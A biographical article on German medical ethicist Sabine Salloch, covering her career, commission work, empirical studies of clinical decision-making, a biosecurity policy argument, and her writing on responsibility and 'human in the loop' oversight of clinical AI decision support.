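# Sabine Salloch: career in medical ethics and work on clinical AI

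## Training, posts and offices from Marburg to Hannover

Sabine Salloch is a German physician and philosopher who specializes in medical ethics. Since August 2020 she has headed the Institute for Ethics, History and Philosophy of Medicine at Hannover Medical School. Her earlier research covered cancer care, home nursing and the methods of ethics. Much of her work since moving to Hannover has been on artificial intelligence in medicine. She also sits on two national ethics commissions, one of which issued a statement on AI in 2021.

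Salloch's work on AI centres on clinical decision support systems, software that advises clinicians on diagnosis, prognosis or treatment for a particular patient. Such a system may mark a suspicious area on a mammogram or estimate how long a patient with cancer is likely to live. Some systems follow if-then rules written by programmers, while others learn patterns from training data. The German Medical Association's ethics commission (Zentrale Ethikkommission) noted in *Entscheidungsunterstützung ärztlicher Tätigkeit durch Künstliche Intelligenz* (2021) that an outsider can hardly reconstruct how many of the systems that learn from data arrive at a recommendation.

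In shared decision-making, clinician and patient choose a treatment together, using medical evidence and the patient's values. The Zentrale Ethikkommission described decision support as a source of information for that joint process. It singled out prognosis as an especially contested use, because a survival estimate could influence whether doctors start a treatment or scale it back. Even a very accurate estimate does not settle how much weight it should carry for a particular patient, or who is responsible for the choice. Medical ethicists worked on both questions long before the software existed, which is the main reason their views on it are relevant. Salloch's views are also relevant because she wrote her philosophy thesis on practical judgement, the capacity to see what a general principle requires in a particular case. It is an open question how much of that capacity a machine can support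 or replace.

### Marburg, Bochum and Greifswald

Salloch studied medicine and philosophy at the University of Marburg from 1999 to 2007, according to her Hannover Medical School staff profile, *Prof. Dr. med. Dr. phil. Sabine Salloch*. A curriculum vitae with the same title, on the website of LAGEN, a gender-research network in Lower Saxony, lists medicine from 1999 to 2006 and philosophy from 2000 to 2007. In 2006 she passed the state examination, obtained her licence to practise and received her medical doctorate (Dr. med.) with a thesis on the history of medicine in the early modern age. German students often do the research for this doctorate while still at medical school. She completed her philosophy studies in 2007 with a Magister Artium, the older German equivalent of a master's degree.

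Salloch then practised as a physician for two years. From 2009 to 2015 she was a researcher at Ruhr University Bochum, where she studied how doctors and patients make decisions in cancer care and also wrote on ethical theory. In *Prinzip und Urteilskraft in der Medizinethik*, she and her Bochum colleagues Schildmann and Vollmann examined what is needed to apply a general principle to a particular situation, which was also the theme of her later thesis.

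Salloch received her doctorate in philosophy (Dr. phil.) in 2015, according to Hannover Medical School and LAGEN. Neither names the university, but it was probably Friedrich-Schiller-Universität Jena. The evidence for Jena is a single record, *Salloch, Sabine 1980-*, in IxTheo, a library catalogue for theology and religious studies. It lists a dissertation at Jena and an affiliation with the philosophical faculty there, but gives the year as 2016. That is probably the year the thesis was published, since German universities usually require publication and cataloguers often go by that date. Salloch's book on judgement in applied ethics, *Prinzip, Erfahrung, Reflexion*, was published by Mentis in 2016, as the bibliography in philosophie.ch's *Sabine Salloch* confirms.

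In 2016 Salloch moved to University Medicine Greifswald as a junior professor, a fixed-term German post in which an early-career scholar researches and teaches independently rather than under a senior chair. She also headed the university's Institute for Ethics and History of Medicine until 2020. In 2017 she completed her habilitation, the German postdoctoral qualification for a full professorship, which candidates earn in a named subject. Hannover Medical School gives hers as ethics, theory and history of medicine, while LAGEN gives it as ethics, philosophy and history of medicine.

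The qualification did not immediately lead to a new post. A job notice from Universitätsmedizin Greifswald (2018), with a closing date in January of that year, still lists Salloch as "JProf." and advertises a doctoral position on self-help groups for people with chronic pancreatic diseases. Salloch became a full professor on moving to Hannover in 2020, at grade W3, the highest on the German professorial pay scale.

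### The Hannover institute and the turn to AI

The institute that Salloch took over had been without a permanent head for almost seven years. The physician Gerald Neitzke ran it as acting director from October 2013 to July 2020, according to Hannover Medical School's *About the Institute*. The school had set up the institute in 1988, after long efforts by the school's first rector, Fritz Hartmann, and appointed the medical historian Wolfgang Eckart to lead it. Eckart left for Heidelberg in 1992, and Brigitte Lohff became head in July 1994. Ethics became a focus later than history, from 1996, and the school strengthened it in December 2002 with a junior professorship for the foundations and teaching of medical ethics.

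At the beginning of 2021, a few months after Salloch arrived, the institute took its present name, which puts ethics first. It had been called the Institute for History, Ethics and Philosophy of Medicine, a name still used in the IxTheo record. The institute still works on history. It keeps the medical school's archives and a library of about 15,000 volumes, and in September 2026 one of its historians, Wiebke Lisner, received a prize for a book on midwives in the Wartheland between 1939 and 1945. The institute is also responsible for the hospital's clinical ethics committee.

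Hannover Medical School's *The team* lists four research working groups. Heiko Stoff leads the group on contemporary history and the history of science in medicine, Neitzke the one on clinical ethics, and Marcel Mertz the one on research ethics and the methodology of bioethics. Salloch leads the group on the ethics and theory of digitalization in health care.

Salloch's grants and publications suggest that she turned to AI around 2020. That year the Federal Ministry of Education and Research began to fund a project on the ethical and social implications of decision support in routine and emergency care, which LAGEN lists as running until 2023. Her first AI papers appeared in 2021, one on machine learning in clinical decision support and one on software that looks for signs of depression in social media. The change of subject was probably more gradual than her move from Greifswald makes it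 look, and some of her thinking about AI may well have started there. R. Müller, a co-author of the depression paper, also wrote with her about genetic testing in hereditary pancreatitis, and pancreatic disease was a topic of her Greifswald years.

Another strand is digital bioethics, in which ethicists use information technology and data science as tools for research on any subject. In a 2023 article, Salloch and her Hannover colleague Frank Ursin asked whether bioethics was seeing the birth of a "digital turn". In October of that year, the German Research Foundation (DFG) began three years of funding for a "Digital Bioethics" network, with Salloch as spokesperson and 14 international experts as members, according to Hannover Medical School's *Announcements*. Its purpose was to coordinate new lines of research and work out how ethicists can use such methods responsibly. The network shares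 people and some technical vocabulary with work on clinical AI, but it should not count as such work in the narrow sense.

The DFG also supports a study of ethical attitudes as learning objectives in medical training. Its page on her grants, *Professorin Dr. Sabine Salloch*, lists the study alongside the network.

In spring 2024 the institute ran a public series called "My physician, AI and me", in which citizens and physicians met several times to discuss artificial intelligence in health care. The Lower Saxony Ministry of Science and Culture funded the meetings under a programme called "Discourses on the Future". Salloch has since discussed the subject in the national daily *Süddeutsche Zeitung*. In the interview, which Hannover Medical School announced under the title "AI cannot take responsibility", she said that responsibility still lies with human beings and that AI learns from data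 which themselves reflect human decisions.

### Two ethics commissions

Salloch's most direct link to the medical profession is through the Central Ethics Commission at the German Medical Association (Bundesärztekammer), the joint body of the country's regional medical chambers. The association's board decided on 18 March 1994 to set up the commission as an independent body because new biomedical knowledge and scarce resources were raising more and more ethical questions for society. The commission has sixteen members from medicine, law, philosophy, theology and the social sciences. Salloch is on its five-person board for the 2025 to 2028 term, according to the association's list of committees as of 10 August 2026 (Bundesärztekammer, 2026). Jan Schildmann, her co-author from Bochum, is also on the board.

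Salloch was already a member of the commission when it took up clinical AI. The members unanimously adopted the statement on decision support on 23 June 2021, and the association's journal, *Deutsches Ärzteblatt*, published it on 23 August. The list of members at the end includes Salloch and the philosopher Dirk Lanzerath, with a note that he led the drafting. Individual sentences therefore can't be attributed to Salloch, though it is fair to count her among the statement's supporters.

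The Zentrale Ethikkommission welcomed decision support where it improves care, but said that physicians always remain responsible for diagnosis and treatment and may not hand that responsibility over to a system. They should check its recommendations for plausibility and know that they will often be unable to follow how it reached them. The commission seems to have recognised that these two demands are hard to meet together, since it added that the whole burden must not fall on individual doctors, and that the people who approve the systems and organise their use have a central part in making them trustworthy. It did not cover software that patients use by themselves, such as symptom checkers, or systems for nurses and physiotherapists.

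The commission's 2021 statement has lasted better than most writing on AI from that year. It predates ChatGPT, whereas the medical association's statement of January 2025, Bundesärztekammer's *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Medizin* (2025), covers language models that draft discharge letters or help prepare patients for consent discussions. But the association's working group went back to the 2021 statement for the ethics, and the association reprinted it in May 2025 in a collection, Bundesärztekammer's *Von ärztlicher Kunst mit Künstlicher Intelligenz* (2025). This reuse is good evidence of the statement's standing within the profession, though it doesn't show what doctors do at the bedside.

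The other body is the Central Ethics Commission for Stem Cell Research, which has legal powers that the medical association's commission lacks. Under the Stem Cell Act of 2002, researchers in Germany who want to import or use human embryonic stem cells must apply to the Robert Koch Institute, the federal public health institute, and the institute cannot approve an application until the commission has given its opinion. As Robert Koch Institute's *Central Ethics Committee for Stem Cell Research* (2023) explains, applicants have to show that

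- the project pursues high-level research aims,
- they have clarified the question as far as possible by other means, for instance in animal cells, and
- they can probably gain the knowledge only with human embryonic stem cells.

The federal government appoints the nine members and nine deputies of the Zentrale Ethik-Kommission für Stammzellenforschung for three years, and they serve without pay. The commission's annual report, *23. Tätigkeitsbericht der Zentralen Ethik-Kommission für Stammzellenforschung* (2026), which the members agreed in April 2026, lists Salloch in one of the two full seats for ethics as of December 2025. She was also one of two deputy chairs, alongside the Tübingen researcher Katja Schenke-Layland. The commission gave opinions on eleven applications during 2025, all favourable. One possible reason is that the law sets the criteria in advance, so applicants who know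 them have good reason not to submit a project that would fail.

### Climate and the ethics of the profession

Alongside AI, Salloch has worked on doctors' obligations regarding climate change. This work began with *Taking a moral holiday?*, a 2022 article with Henk Jasper van Gils-Schmidt about the margins of professional ethics. It uses the American philosopher Christine Korsgaard's concept of a practical identity, a description under which people value themselves and find their actions worth doing, such as being a doctor, a parent or a citizen. Each identity brings obligations with it. In 2023 van Gils-Schmidt and Salloch applied the concept to the climate in a feature article published with commentaries, arguing that ecological sustainability is a proper concern of medical action and of the profession's ethics. A systematic review of reasons, a structured literature search that collects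 the arguments for and against a practice, followed in 2025 and covered sustainability in clinical decisions. Another 2025 article, on planetary health in the *American Journal of Bioethics*, dealt with research rather than treatment. The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's code for research on human beings, has included a demand for ecological sustainability since 2013, but few ethicists had examined how to put it into practice. According to Hannover Medical School, the article made concrete proposals for bringing sustainability into the ethical review of studies. It paid particular attention to a study's value for society.

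## Research on clinical practice and moral judgement in Bochum and Greifswald

Before she turned to AI, Salloch mostly studied how doctors, nurses and patients make moral decisions, and what a philosopher can learn by observing or questioning them. Much of this work was empirical ethics, which combines social-science data on practice or attitudes with argument about what ought to be done. Facts about what people do or think cannot by themselves establish what they should do, and philosophers call drawing such a conclusion from facts alone the is-ought fallacy. For example, if most nurses in a country support legal euthanasia, it follows that euthanasia should be legal only if one adds a further premise, such as that the law ought to follow the opinion of nurses, and no survey can establish that premise.

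### Facts, norms and opinion polls

Salloch, Schildmann and Vollmann (2012), in *Empirical research in medical ethics*, raised this objection to work in their own field. One of their examples was a telephone survey of French hospital nurses, in which 48% supported legalizing euthanasia and 29% supported legalizing physician-assisted suicide. Nurses who reported training in palliative care were less likely to favour legalization. The researchers who conducted the survey recommended better knowledge of palliative care, partly because it could help clarify the debate over euthanasia. Salloch and colleagues did not object to the training. But given its link with lower support for legalization, a reader could take the recommendation as an implicit judgement against legalization, which the researchers had never argued for. Ethicists call such hidden value judgements cryptonormative.

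Other researchers avoid the fallacy by drawing no moral conclusion. For example, a survey of 1,052 physicians in Vermont found that opinion on legalizing assisted suicide was polarized and that about half of the respondents said they would take part if it became legal. Salloch and her co-authors counted the lack of a moral conclusion as a shortcoming too. They argued that the facts an ethicist needs depend on the ethical theory being used, so researchers who collect data first and think about ethics later will produce useful work only by luck. That is a good reason to plan a study with a moral question in mind. It is less clear that every survey must answer the question in the same paper, since other ethicists can use careful descriptive data, and Salloch and her co-authors allowed that such data can be valuable.

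They answered the is-ought objection by keeping the data and stating the missing moral premise openly. They wanted researchers to formulate the empirical and moral questions before starting, and to work out how an answer to one would bear on the other. Ethicists and social scientists would then keep checking each other's assumptions until publication. In a model taken from Carlo Leget and colleagues, the social scientist describes people's motives while the ethicist examines the concepts they use. Later, the ethicist weighs the arguments, and the social scientist looks for untested factual claims in the ethicist's theory. Stating the moral premise meets the logical objection, because the conclusion no longer rests on facts alone, but it does not settle which premise to choose. They also conceded that they had not settled how much moral argument an empirical paper must contain.

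In *Ethics by opinion poll?* (2014), the same three authors focused on attitude surveys. They doubted, on theoretical, methodological and pragmatic grounds, that survey results alone can justify a moral judgement, and described what surveys can do instead.

One use of empirical research in ethics is to supply an ethical theory with facts. Theories differ in how much data they need, what kind, and how they use it. A utilitarian would count widespread distress at a practice as a harm to weigh against its benefits. A Kantian would care more about whether patients understand what they are consenting to, and would not treat a majority's approval as an argument. Ethicists who look for a reflective equilibrium adjust principles and judgements about cases until the two fit together. They may include the judgements of experienced nurses, while treating those judgements as open to correction.

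Surveys can also help ethicists detect and describe new moral problems. But as the authors had pointed out in 2012, someone still has to decide what makes a difficulty moral and not simply practical.

Surveys can also help with what the German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher calls moral pragmatics, the work of making a norm effective in society. Legislators who learn from a survey that the public is deeply divided on assisted suicide can prepare for that before a new law takes effect, though the survey can't show that the law is right.

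In *The use of empirical research in bioethics*, a survey of 200 researchers in twelve European countries, 78% considered empirical research valuable for normative analysis, but only 28.5% saw a clear method for integrating the two. The 25 researchers in *Acceptable objectives of empirical research in bioethics* all agreed that such research may identify ethical issues in practice. Nine rejected using it to draw normative recommendations, while 18 accepted it as a source of morality for building new principles or rules. Salloch and her co-authors would probably not go that far.

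### Who decides about cancer treatment

In *Medical expertise and patient involvement* (2014), Salloch, Ritter and colleagues studied decisions in the oncology department of a German university hospital. They observed the outpatient clinic, ward rounds and tumour conferences without taking part, and analysed transcripts of their observations. At a tumour conference, specialists discuss a patient's treatment, usually without the patient present.

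Patients who were present actively put forward their wishes, but doctors mentioned the wishes of absent patients only irregularly. Doctors also narrowed down the treatment options before involving patients in the decision. Decisions about risky treatments, in particular, were considered a matter of the physician's professional expertise.

Some preselection is unavoidable, since a doctor need not offer a drug that cannot work. But "this drug won't shrink the tumour" is a medical claim, while "two more months aren't worth the side effects" is a judgement about the patient's life. A doctor who rules out an option before the conversation may be relying on either, and the patient cannot tell which. Salloch and colleagues called for further discussion of how far medical expertise reaches and whether doctors may decide on treatment without consulting the patient. They did not conclude that the doctors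 were wrong, which fits their own rule about method, because settling the question would require a premise about who is entitled to weigh the risks.

Researchers in Hamburg later found much the same, which suggests that the findings were not peculiar to one department. For *In Absentia*, Hahlweg, Hoffmann and colleagues (2015) observed 15 tumour conferences at the university cancer centre there and found that doctors rarely discussed patients' preferences. For *How are decisions made in cancer care?*, observers followed 54 consultations and the work on two wards, and found that doctors mostly made the decisions.

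Inviting patients to the conference is the obvious remedy, but it seems to help less than one might hope from the Bochum observations. *Patient participation in multidisciplinary tumor conferences* (Ansmann, Heuser and colleagues, 2021) found that 61% of patients who had attended their own conference reported being involved in the decision, which leaves a large minority who attended but reported no such involvement.

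### Principles and practical judgement

Salloch's 2016 book, *Prinzip, Erfahrung, Reflexion* ("Principle, Experience, Reflection"), is about practical judgement. Doctors need this judgement because even those determined to respect a patient's wishes may not know what doing so requires. The book's thesis, reflected in its title, is that a principle needs experience and reflection before it can guide a decision.

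An invented case shows the difficulty. A 74-year-old woman's leukaemia has come back. Intensive chemotherapy offers some chance of a long remission but could kill her within weeks. A milder treatment would probably give her several months, mostly at home. Her doctor, who accepts the principle of respect for autonomy, explains both options, and she answers, "You decide, I trust you."

The principle now supports two incompatible courses of action. The doctor can accept the patient's answer, because choosing to let someone else decide is itself a decision. The doctor can also press her to say more, because the choice depends on how she values time at home against a chance of longer life, and only she knows that. The doctor has to choose between these courses based on the details of the case. Her answer deserves more weight if she gave it after several calm conversations than if she gave it late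 at night after bad news. If she has mentioned a granddaughter's wedding next month, she may already have said what matters most to her.

Adding a further rule to the principle, such as "accept delegation from a patient who is well informed", still leaves the doctor to judge whether this patient is well informed. Immanuel Kant made the general point in the *Critique of Pure Reason* that if applying a rule always took another rule, the series would never end, so at some point a person must simply see that the case falls under the rule. Kant thought that people can practise this ability but cannot learn it from instruction.

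Any such view is weakest on accountability. Two experienced doctors may judge the same case differently, and what they call judgement can be mere habit. Doctors can partly address this by naming the details that influenced them, which colleagues or the patient can then dispute. Salloch later drew on the same idea in the debate on AI.

### Interviews with locum doctors and families

Salloch's Greifswald publications include several studies of how people experience moral demands in health care. The first concerned locum physicians, whom hospitals hire for days or weeks at a time to fill gaps. Germany had about 4,000 to 5,000 locums, who were a fairly new group. Salloch, Apitzsch and colleagues interviewed 13 of them and five permanently employed hospital doctors for *Locum physicians' professional ethos* (2018). They held the interviews in 2014, before Salloch moved to Greifswald, and compared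 the answers with the duties to patients, colleagues and society set out in professional codes.

The two groups disagreed most about patient care. The locums considered themselves more patient-centred than the permanent doctors because they stood outside the hospital's hierarchy, felt less financial pressure and had less paperwork. The permanent doctors saw no such advantage, and one recalled locums who did not go at night to see patients who might have been in pain. Both groups described their cooperation as mostly good, and junior doctors were glad to learn from experienced specialists, but locums sometimes annoyed the nurses by not knowing the hospital's routines. The interviewees saw the locums as only a stopgap for the shortage of doctors.

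Researchers would need patients' own accounts or data on their care, not just these eighteen interviews, to determine which group was right about the patients. Salloch and colleagues warned that few locums who work mainly for the money may have volunteered, because participants were unpaid. The employed doctors were mostly junior, which may explain why they valued the locums as teachers.

Another Greifswald study, published in 2020, was about the role of time in intensive care decisions. Time matters morally because waiting can clarify a prognosis but can also prolong a treatment that turns out not to help.

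The work on hereditary chronic pancreatitis began in Greifswald in 2017. This rare genetic disease causes repeated attacks of inflammation in the pancreas and long-term damage. A child of an affected parent typically has a 50% chance of inheriting the gene variant, and doctors can treat the symptoms but not the cause. *Perceptions of genetic testing in patients with hereditary chronic pancreatitis* (Müller, Aghdassi et al., 2020) draws on interviews with 17 patients and seven relatives, followed by a group discussion with two more patients and their partners. Regina Müller conducted the interviews and analysed the transcripts with Salloch, the senior author.

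Most participants rejected testing at birth or in early childhood, and many thought adolescence was a suitable time. Some had been tested as children but never learned the result. Others remembered worried parents who had kept them from sports, horse riding or travel abroad. Several families had gone to the doctor and taken the test together, sometimes without first asking whether everyone wanted to. The risk of passing on the disease strongly influenced decisions about having children. One patient compared it to Russian roulette. Another, whose mother urged the same choice, had decided against a third child after hearing the odds.

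Müller and colleagues concluded that genetic counselling should pay more attention to pressures within the family. This conclusion combines evidence from the interviews that such pressures exist with the premise, already in professional guidance on genetic testing, that the person tested should be free to decide. Participants in the group discussion worried about the effects of growing up with a test result, but the researchers noted that recent reviews had not confirmed that predictive testing does psychological harm.

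After about the twentieth interview, the researchers heard only variations on topics they already knew, which qualitative researchers call saturation. They held four more to make sure. Two dozen interviews may well bring out most of the reasons that people in a particular group have for or against a test, but are too few to establish how common each reason is. The range of reasons may also be narrower than among patients at large, since the researchers recruited through a self-help organization and spoke to only one patient during an acute episode.

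### Biological research that others could misuse

Salloch's 2018 argument about biosecurity draws on the sociology of the professions rather than on interviews. It addresses dual-use research of concern, which is life sciences research whose results others could directly misuse to cause serious harm. For example, scientists have reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus and altered a bird flu virus to spread more easily among mammals.

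Germany had two competing proposals for controlling such work. In 2014 the German Ethics Council, which advises parliament and government, called for binding law and a national commission that researchers would have to consult. The DFG and the National Academy of Sciences preferred that scientists regulate themselves. In 2016 their joint committee suggested that existing research ethics committees, which normally protect participants in medical studies, could take on the reviews.

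Salloch (2018), in *The dual use of research ethics committees*, argued that such committees are not enough to protect biosecurity. The usual case for letting a profession regulate itself is that it binds its members to ethical rules and that it alone has the knowledge to judge their work. Neither reason applies well to biosecurity. Professional rules bind scientists, but the main danger comes from outsiders who use published results or materials. The committees include doctors, lawyers and ethicists, but they lack expertise in terrorism and biological warfare, and security agencies are unlikely to share secret information with them. Scientists also have an interest in letting research go ahead, which makes them imperfect judges of when to stop it.

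Salloch wanted to keep self-control for education, raising awareness and advising colleagues who see a risk in their own projects, and to add legal oversight for high-risk research. She accepted that this restricts academic freedom, but thought that freedom cannot always prevail when research could lead to a catastrophe for large parts of the population.

A later proposal, *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern*, cites her on the committees' need for special expertise but recommends that they formally take on the task. It would give them standard screening questions, compulsory training and access to a national advisory panel. These measures would partly close the gap in knowledge but do less about the conflict of interest, because scientists would still be judging scientists. Salloch's argument is therefore stronger against letting the committees decide alone than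 against using them to spot risky projects and pass them on.

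## Arguments about responsibility and judgement when doctors use AI

Salloch also drew on the sociology of the professions for one of her first arguments about clinical AI. In *The ethics of machine learning-based clinical decision support*, Heyen and Salloch (2021) asked what doctors do for patients beyond applying expert knowledge, and how software that learns from data might affect that work. They used a theory by the German sociologist Ulrich Oevermann, in which a patient brings a problem they cannot solve alone and the doctor works on that problem rather than one the doctor considers more important.

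The doctor also has to withstand three tensions. Patients depend on the doctor, but must themselves agree to that dependence. They come as whole people, yet the doctor may ask about private matters only as far as the treatment requires. And the doctor has to apply general knowledge to an individual case. A doctor who resolves any of them entirely in one direction is no longer acting as a professional, so doctors can use guidelines but cannot apply them mechanically. Heyen and Salloch argued that decision support can push doctors towards one-sided solutions.

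| Tension | Too far one way | Too far the other way |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence and autonomy | The doctor follows every recommendation without discussing it | The doctor leaves the patient to decide without advice |
| Professional role and whole person | The doctor treats the patient as a mere source of data | The doctor uses private data for purposes outside medicine |
| General knowledge and individual case | The doctor relies on the system despite doubts | The doctor gets lost in the details of the case |

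They concluded that the more routinely doctors use a system, the more they must do to offset its influence. Doctors should explain its weaknesses, mention other interpretations and ask about facts it leaves out. For instance, the right time for an operation may depend on the patient's job or family.

The theory also has consequences for unexpected findings, such as when software predicts a heart problem in a patient who came about something else. Heyen and Salloch thought that doctor and patient should discuss this possibility beforehand, and that the doctor may pass on such findings only if the patient has agreed to receive them. They pointed to genetic counselling, where patients have a recognized right not to know. They were more cautious about a right to refuse AI altogether. If the systems prove safe and effective, hospitals would need good reasons to keep older methods available, since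 patients have no general right to outdated care.

The theory describes an ideal, but in Bochum Salloch observed oncologists narrowing down the options before patients had a say. Software may therefore worsen an existing imbalance. Heyen and Salloch also wrote in 2021 that the systems do not fully account for a patient's personality, life situation or culture. That premise is now dated, because language models can process pages of free text about all three. The argument about whose problem the doctor is working on does not depend on that limitation.

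### Software that looks for signs of depression

Heyen and Salloch assumed that a doctor stands between the software and the patient. *Artificial Intelligence, Social Media and Depression* (2021), by Laacke, Müller, Schomerus and Salloch, deals with a case where there may be no doctor. Some programs analyse social media posts to identify users who may be at risk of depression before they have had any contact with the health system.

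In the standard account by the American ethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, people choose autonomously if they act intentionally, with understanding and free of controlling influences. Doctors can apply these criteria when they ask a patient to agree to a blood test. The criteria are harder to apply when a student posts online that she can't sleep and the platform then shows her the number of a counselling service. She intended to write the post, but not to have a psychiatric assessment. Laacke and her co-authors argued that the standard account does not sufficiently cover such cases and proposed an extended concept called health-related digital autonomy.

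The message might help the student, even save her life, so the argument does not rule out such software. But asking for her consent after the program has produced a result is too late, because someone already has health information about her that she never asked for. A useful account of her autonomy has to start earlier, with whether anyone may draw conclusions about her health from her posts and who may learn those conclusions.

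### Patients as co-reasoners

Many rules on AI require a "human in the loop", a person who reviews or makes decisions to which an AI system contributes. Salloch and Eriksen (2024), in *What Are Humans Doing in the Loop?*, objected that nobody had clearly said what this person should do. Regulators often seem to expect that humans and machines will each do what they are best at. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers who fall into it add a person to make up for a machine's weaknesses and overlook how the two affect each other.

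One such effect is automation bias. Clinicians often replace their own judgement with a system's recommendation, even when theirs was better. According to the reviews that Salloch and Eriksen cite, warning doctors about the bias or holding them more accountable helps little. Doctors who see a system fail become somewhat more careful, but mostly about the same kind of recommendation. A doctor's signature is therefore poor evidence that the doctor thought about the decision.

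As a remedy, Salloch and Eriksen propose co-reasoning, in which doctor and patient work out together what the situation requires and take each other's claims seriously. They took the idea from the philosopher Onora O'Neill, who reads Kant as saying that people who reason together are "fellow workers", none of whom can dictate the result. In shared decision-making, as they describe it, the patient mainly contributes informed preferences, while a patient who co-reasons can also question the facts. This takes no medical training, because even a simple question such as "Why do you agree with the computer?" obliges the doctor to find an independent reason.

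Salloch and Eriksen supported this with research showing that people think more carefully when they know they will have to give reasons but don't know which ones. This fits poorly with the finding that greater accountability did little to reduce automation bias. They replied that a conversation exerts a different, more dynamic pressure. This is plausible, but they did not cite a trial in which patients' questions made doctors less likely to follow bad advice.

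The other half of their account concerns practical judgement, the subject of Salloch's 2016 book. Guidelines on AI usually list principles such as accuracy, explainability and respect for autonomy, and tell people to balance them. Salloch and Eriksen objected, again following O'Neill, that there is no scale for weighing one principle against another. For them, practical judgement means integrating the principles, or trying to satisfy them all at once by interpreting each in the light of the others. O'Neill compares this to an equation that becomes solvable once there are enough constraints.

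Their most useful illustration is software that predicts whether a patient will misuse opioids. Suppose a man asks for stronger pain relief two weeks after a back operation. His doctor would normally prescribe an opioid for a few days, but the software rates his risk as high. If the rule requires only a sign-off, the doctor can read the score, refuse the drug and confirm the decision, and the record will show that a human was in the loop.

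A doctor acting as a co-reasoner tells the patient about the score and explains that it rises when several doctors prescribe opioids to the same person. The patient answers that the surgeon, the emergency department and a weekend locum each gave him a few tablets for the same operation. The doctor can check this factual claim. The patient also mentions that he once had trouble coming off sleeping pills, which wasn't in the software's data. The doctor now has a reason to distrust the score and a separate reason to be careful.

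The principles become more specific in this conversation. Explainability requires giving the man enough information to notice a mistake about himself, but not explaining the algorithm in detail. Accuracy depends on whether the score fits someone with three prescribers and one operation, as well as on how well it works on average. Avoiding harm means avoiding untreated pain as well as addiction. The doctor and the man might agree on five days' supply from a single doctor, with a telephone call on the third day. The doctor might still refuse, but could then give the man a better reason than the score.

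A sceptic could say that the doctor has simply weighed pain against the risk of addiction and called it something else. Salloch and Eriksen conceded that some conflicts remain even after good reasoning, and wanted hospitals to settle them through bodies that include patients. Their account is clearer about who should take part in a decision than about how to make it when the participants still disagree.

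### Commentaries and a challenge from better machines

The *American Journal of Bioethics* published 17 commentaries on the article, and its authors replied. The sharpest objections came from Holm and Ploug (2024), in *Co-Reasoning and Epistemic Inequality in AI Supported Medical Decision-Making*. They compared the doctor to a car mechanic, who should explain the diagnosis if the customer asks and respond to a polite challenge. But the customer may also drop off the car and collect it later without discussing the repair. Similarly, they argued, doctors should make co-reasoning possible, but patients have no duty to take part. They added that the reasons for listening to patients have nothing to do with AI.

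They are right about the duty, and Salloch and Eriksen's account doesn't require one. The second point is only partly right. Doctors had good reasons to listen to patients before computers, but automation bias gives them another.

Holm and Ploug also objected to Salloch and Eriksen's remark that an explanation succeeds if it establishes trust. A doctor who knew which facts about a system reassure patients could mention only those, which would be deceptive. The objection is sound against the remark as worded, but Salloch and Eriksen could answer it, without changing the rest of their argument, by requiring that the explanation give patients good grounds for trust.

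Other commentators asked whether the role suits every patient. They included Rosalind McDougall, whose work on AI and patients' values Salloch and Eriksen had used, and Kristin Kostick Quenet and Syed Shahzeb Ayaz, who pointed to limits in people's capacity to reason. Salloch and Eriksen had partly anticipated this in the original article. They left the form of co-reasoning open because a screening appointment differs from a choice of treatment, and children differ from adults. They also distinguished between being answerable and being accountable. A patient who joins in the reasoning may have to respond to questions, but does not become liable for the result.

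Salloch and Eriksen responded in December 2024 with *Some Extensions of the Loop*. The title suggests that they took many of the comments as additions to their proposal. That would be fair for several of them, since commentators had wanted to bring in designers, start co-reasoning earlier in development or involve patients in governing the systems. The reply opens by defining decision support as a means of improving care through better medical decisions.

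Michael Abramoff and Danton Char's commentary is harder to accommodate in this way. Its title asks what to do with physicians when an autonomous system is better for patients. In August 2026 Ezekiel Emanuel, Vinod Khosla and two co-authors took up the same theme in *JAMA*. As Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) reported, they expect autonomous AI to be ready for some cognitive medical tasks by 2030 and think keeping humans in the loop may worsen results. Part of their evidence is a meta-analysis of 106 studies of people working with AI. According to Physicians Practice (2026), adding a person helped only when that person alone did better than the AI. They also cite a system at Cedars-Sinai that gave optimal treatment recommendations in 77.1% of 461 real cases, compared with 67.1% for physicians.

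epocrates, a medical reference service, noted that two of the four authors have commercial interests in autonomous care. The physician Sumant Ranji urged caution for another reason in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, citing medicine's decades of experience with measuring the quality of care. An optimal recommendation is also not the same as a patient who gets better. Even so, the evidence counts heavily against a doctor who merely checks and signs.

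Salloch and Eriksen reject that role too, so the dispute is about what should replace it. Their best answer is that patients, like the man with the three prescribers, know things about themselves that a system may not. But according to the *JAMA* paper, AI already gathers information from patients as well as doctors do, or better. If the man could correct the score by talking to the software directly, the case for a doctor would rest less on knowledge and more on responsibility.

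### Who is responsible for a mistake

Salloch's interview with the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* appeared between October 2025 and September 2026, judging by its place among Hannover Medical School's announcements. She said there that AI cannot take responsibility, a common view among ethicists. Verdicchio and Perin (2022) defend this view in *When Doctors and AI Interact*, where they argue that moral agency requires autonomy and sentience, which AI systems lack. It follows that only humans can be responsible for what happens when doctors use these systems, though not necessarily the doctors, since other people design, sell, approve and buy them.

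Smith, Birchley and Ives (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making*, object to a division in which companies influence treatment while doctors take all the blame. They call the doctor in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Their argument runs as follows:

1. People are responsible for the results of an action if they acted voluntarily and could reasonably have foreseen those results.
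2. Software companies choose to build systems that influence clinical decisions.
3. They can foresee that a system will sometimes give harmful advice, and that a doctor will sometimes follow it without noticing.
4. They therefore share responsibility for the harm.

A warning to double-check the results does not release the company from responsibility. The company sells the AI system for its ability to find things that doctors cannot, so doctors often cannot tell an error from a discovery. They are at fault if they follow wrong advice or override advice that turns out to be right. They may not be free to refuse the software if a national body recommends it, the hospital has paid for it and the patient wants it.

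Smith and colleagues illustrate shared responsibility with a real model that no hospital used. It rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk because they were less likely to die, but they died less often because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. If a busy doctor had followed the model and sent one of these patients home, the doctor and the company would have shared the blame, because the doctor should have known better and the company could have foreseen the mistake. Smith and colleagues admit that their argument is weaker if systems can explain themselves adequately, though they doubt that the most complex ones ever will.

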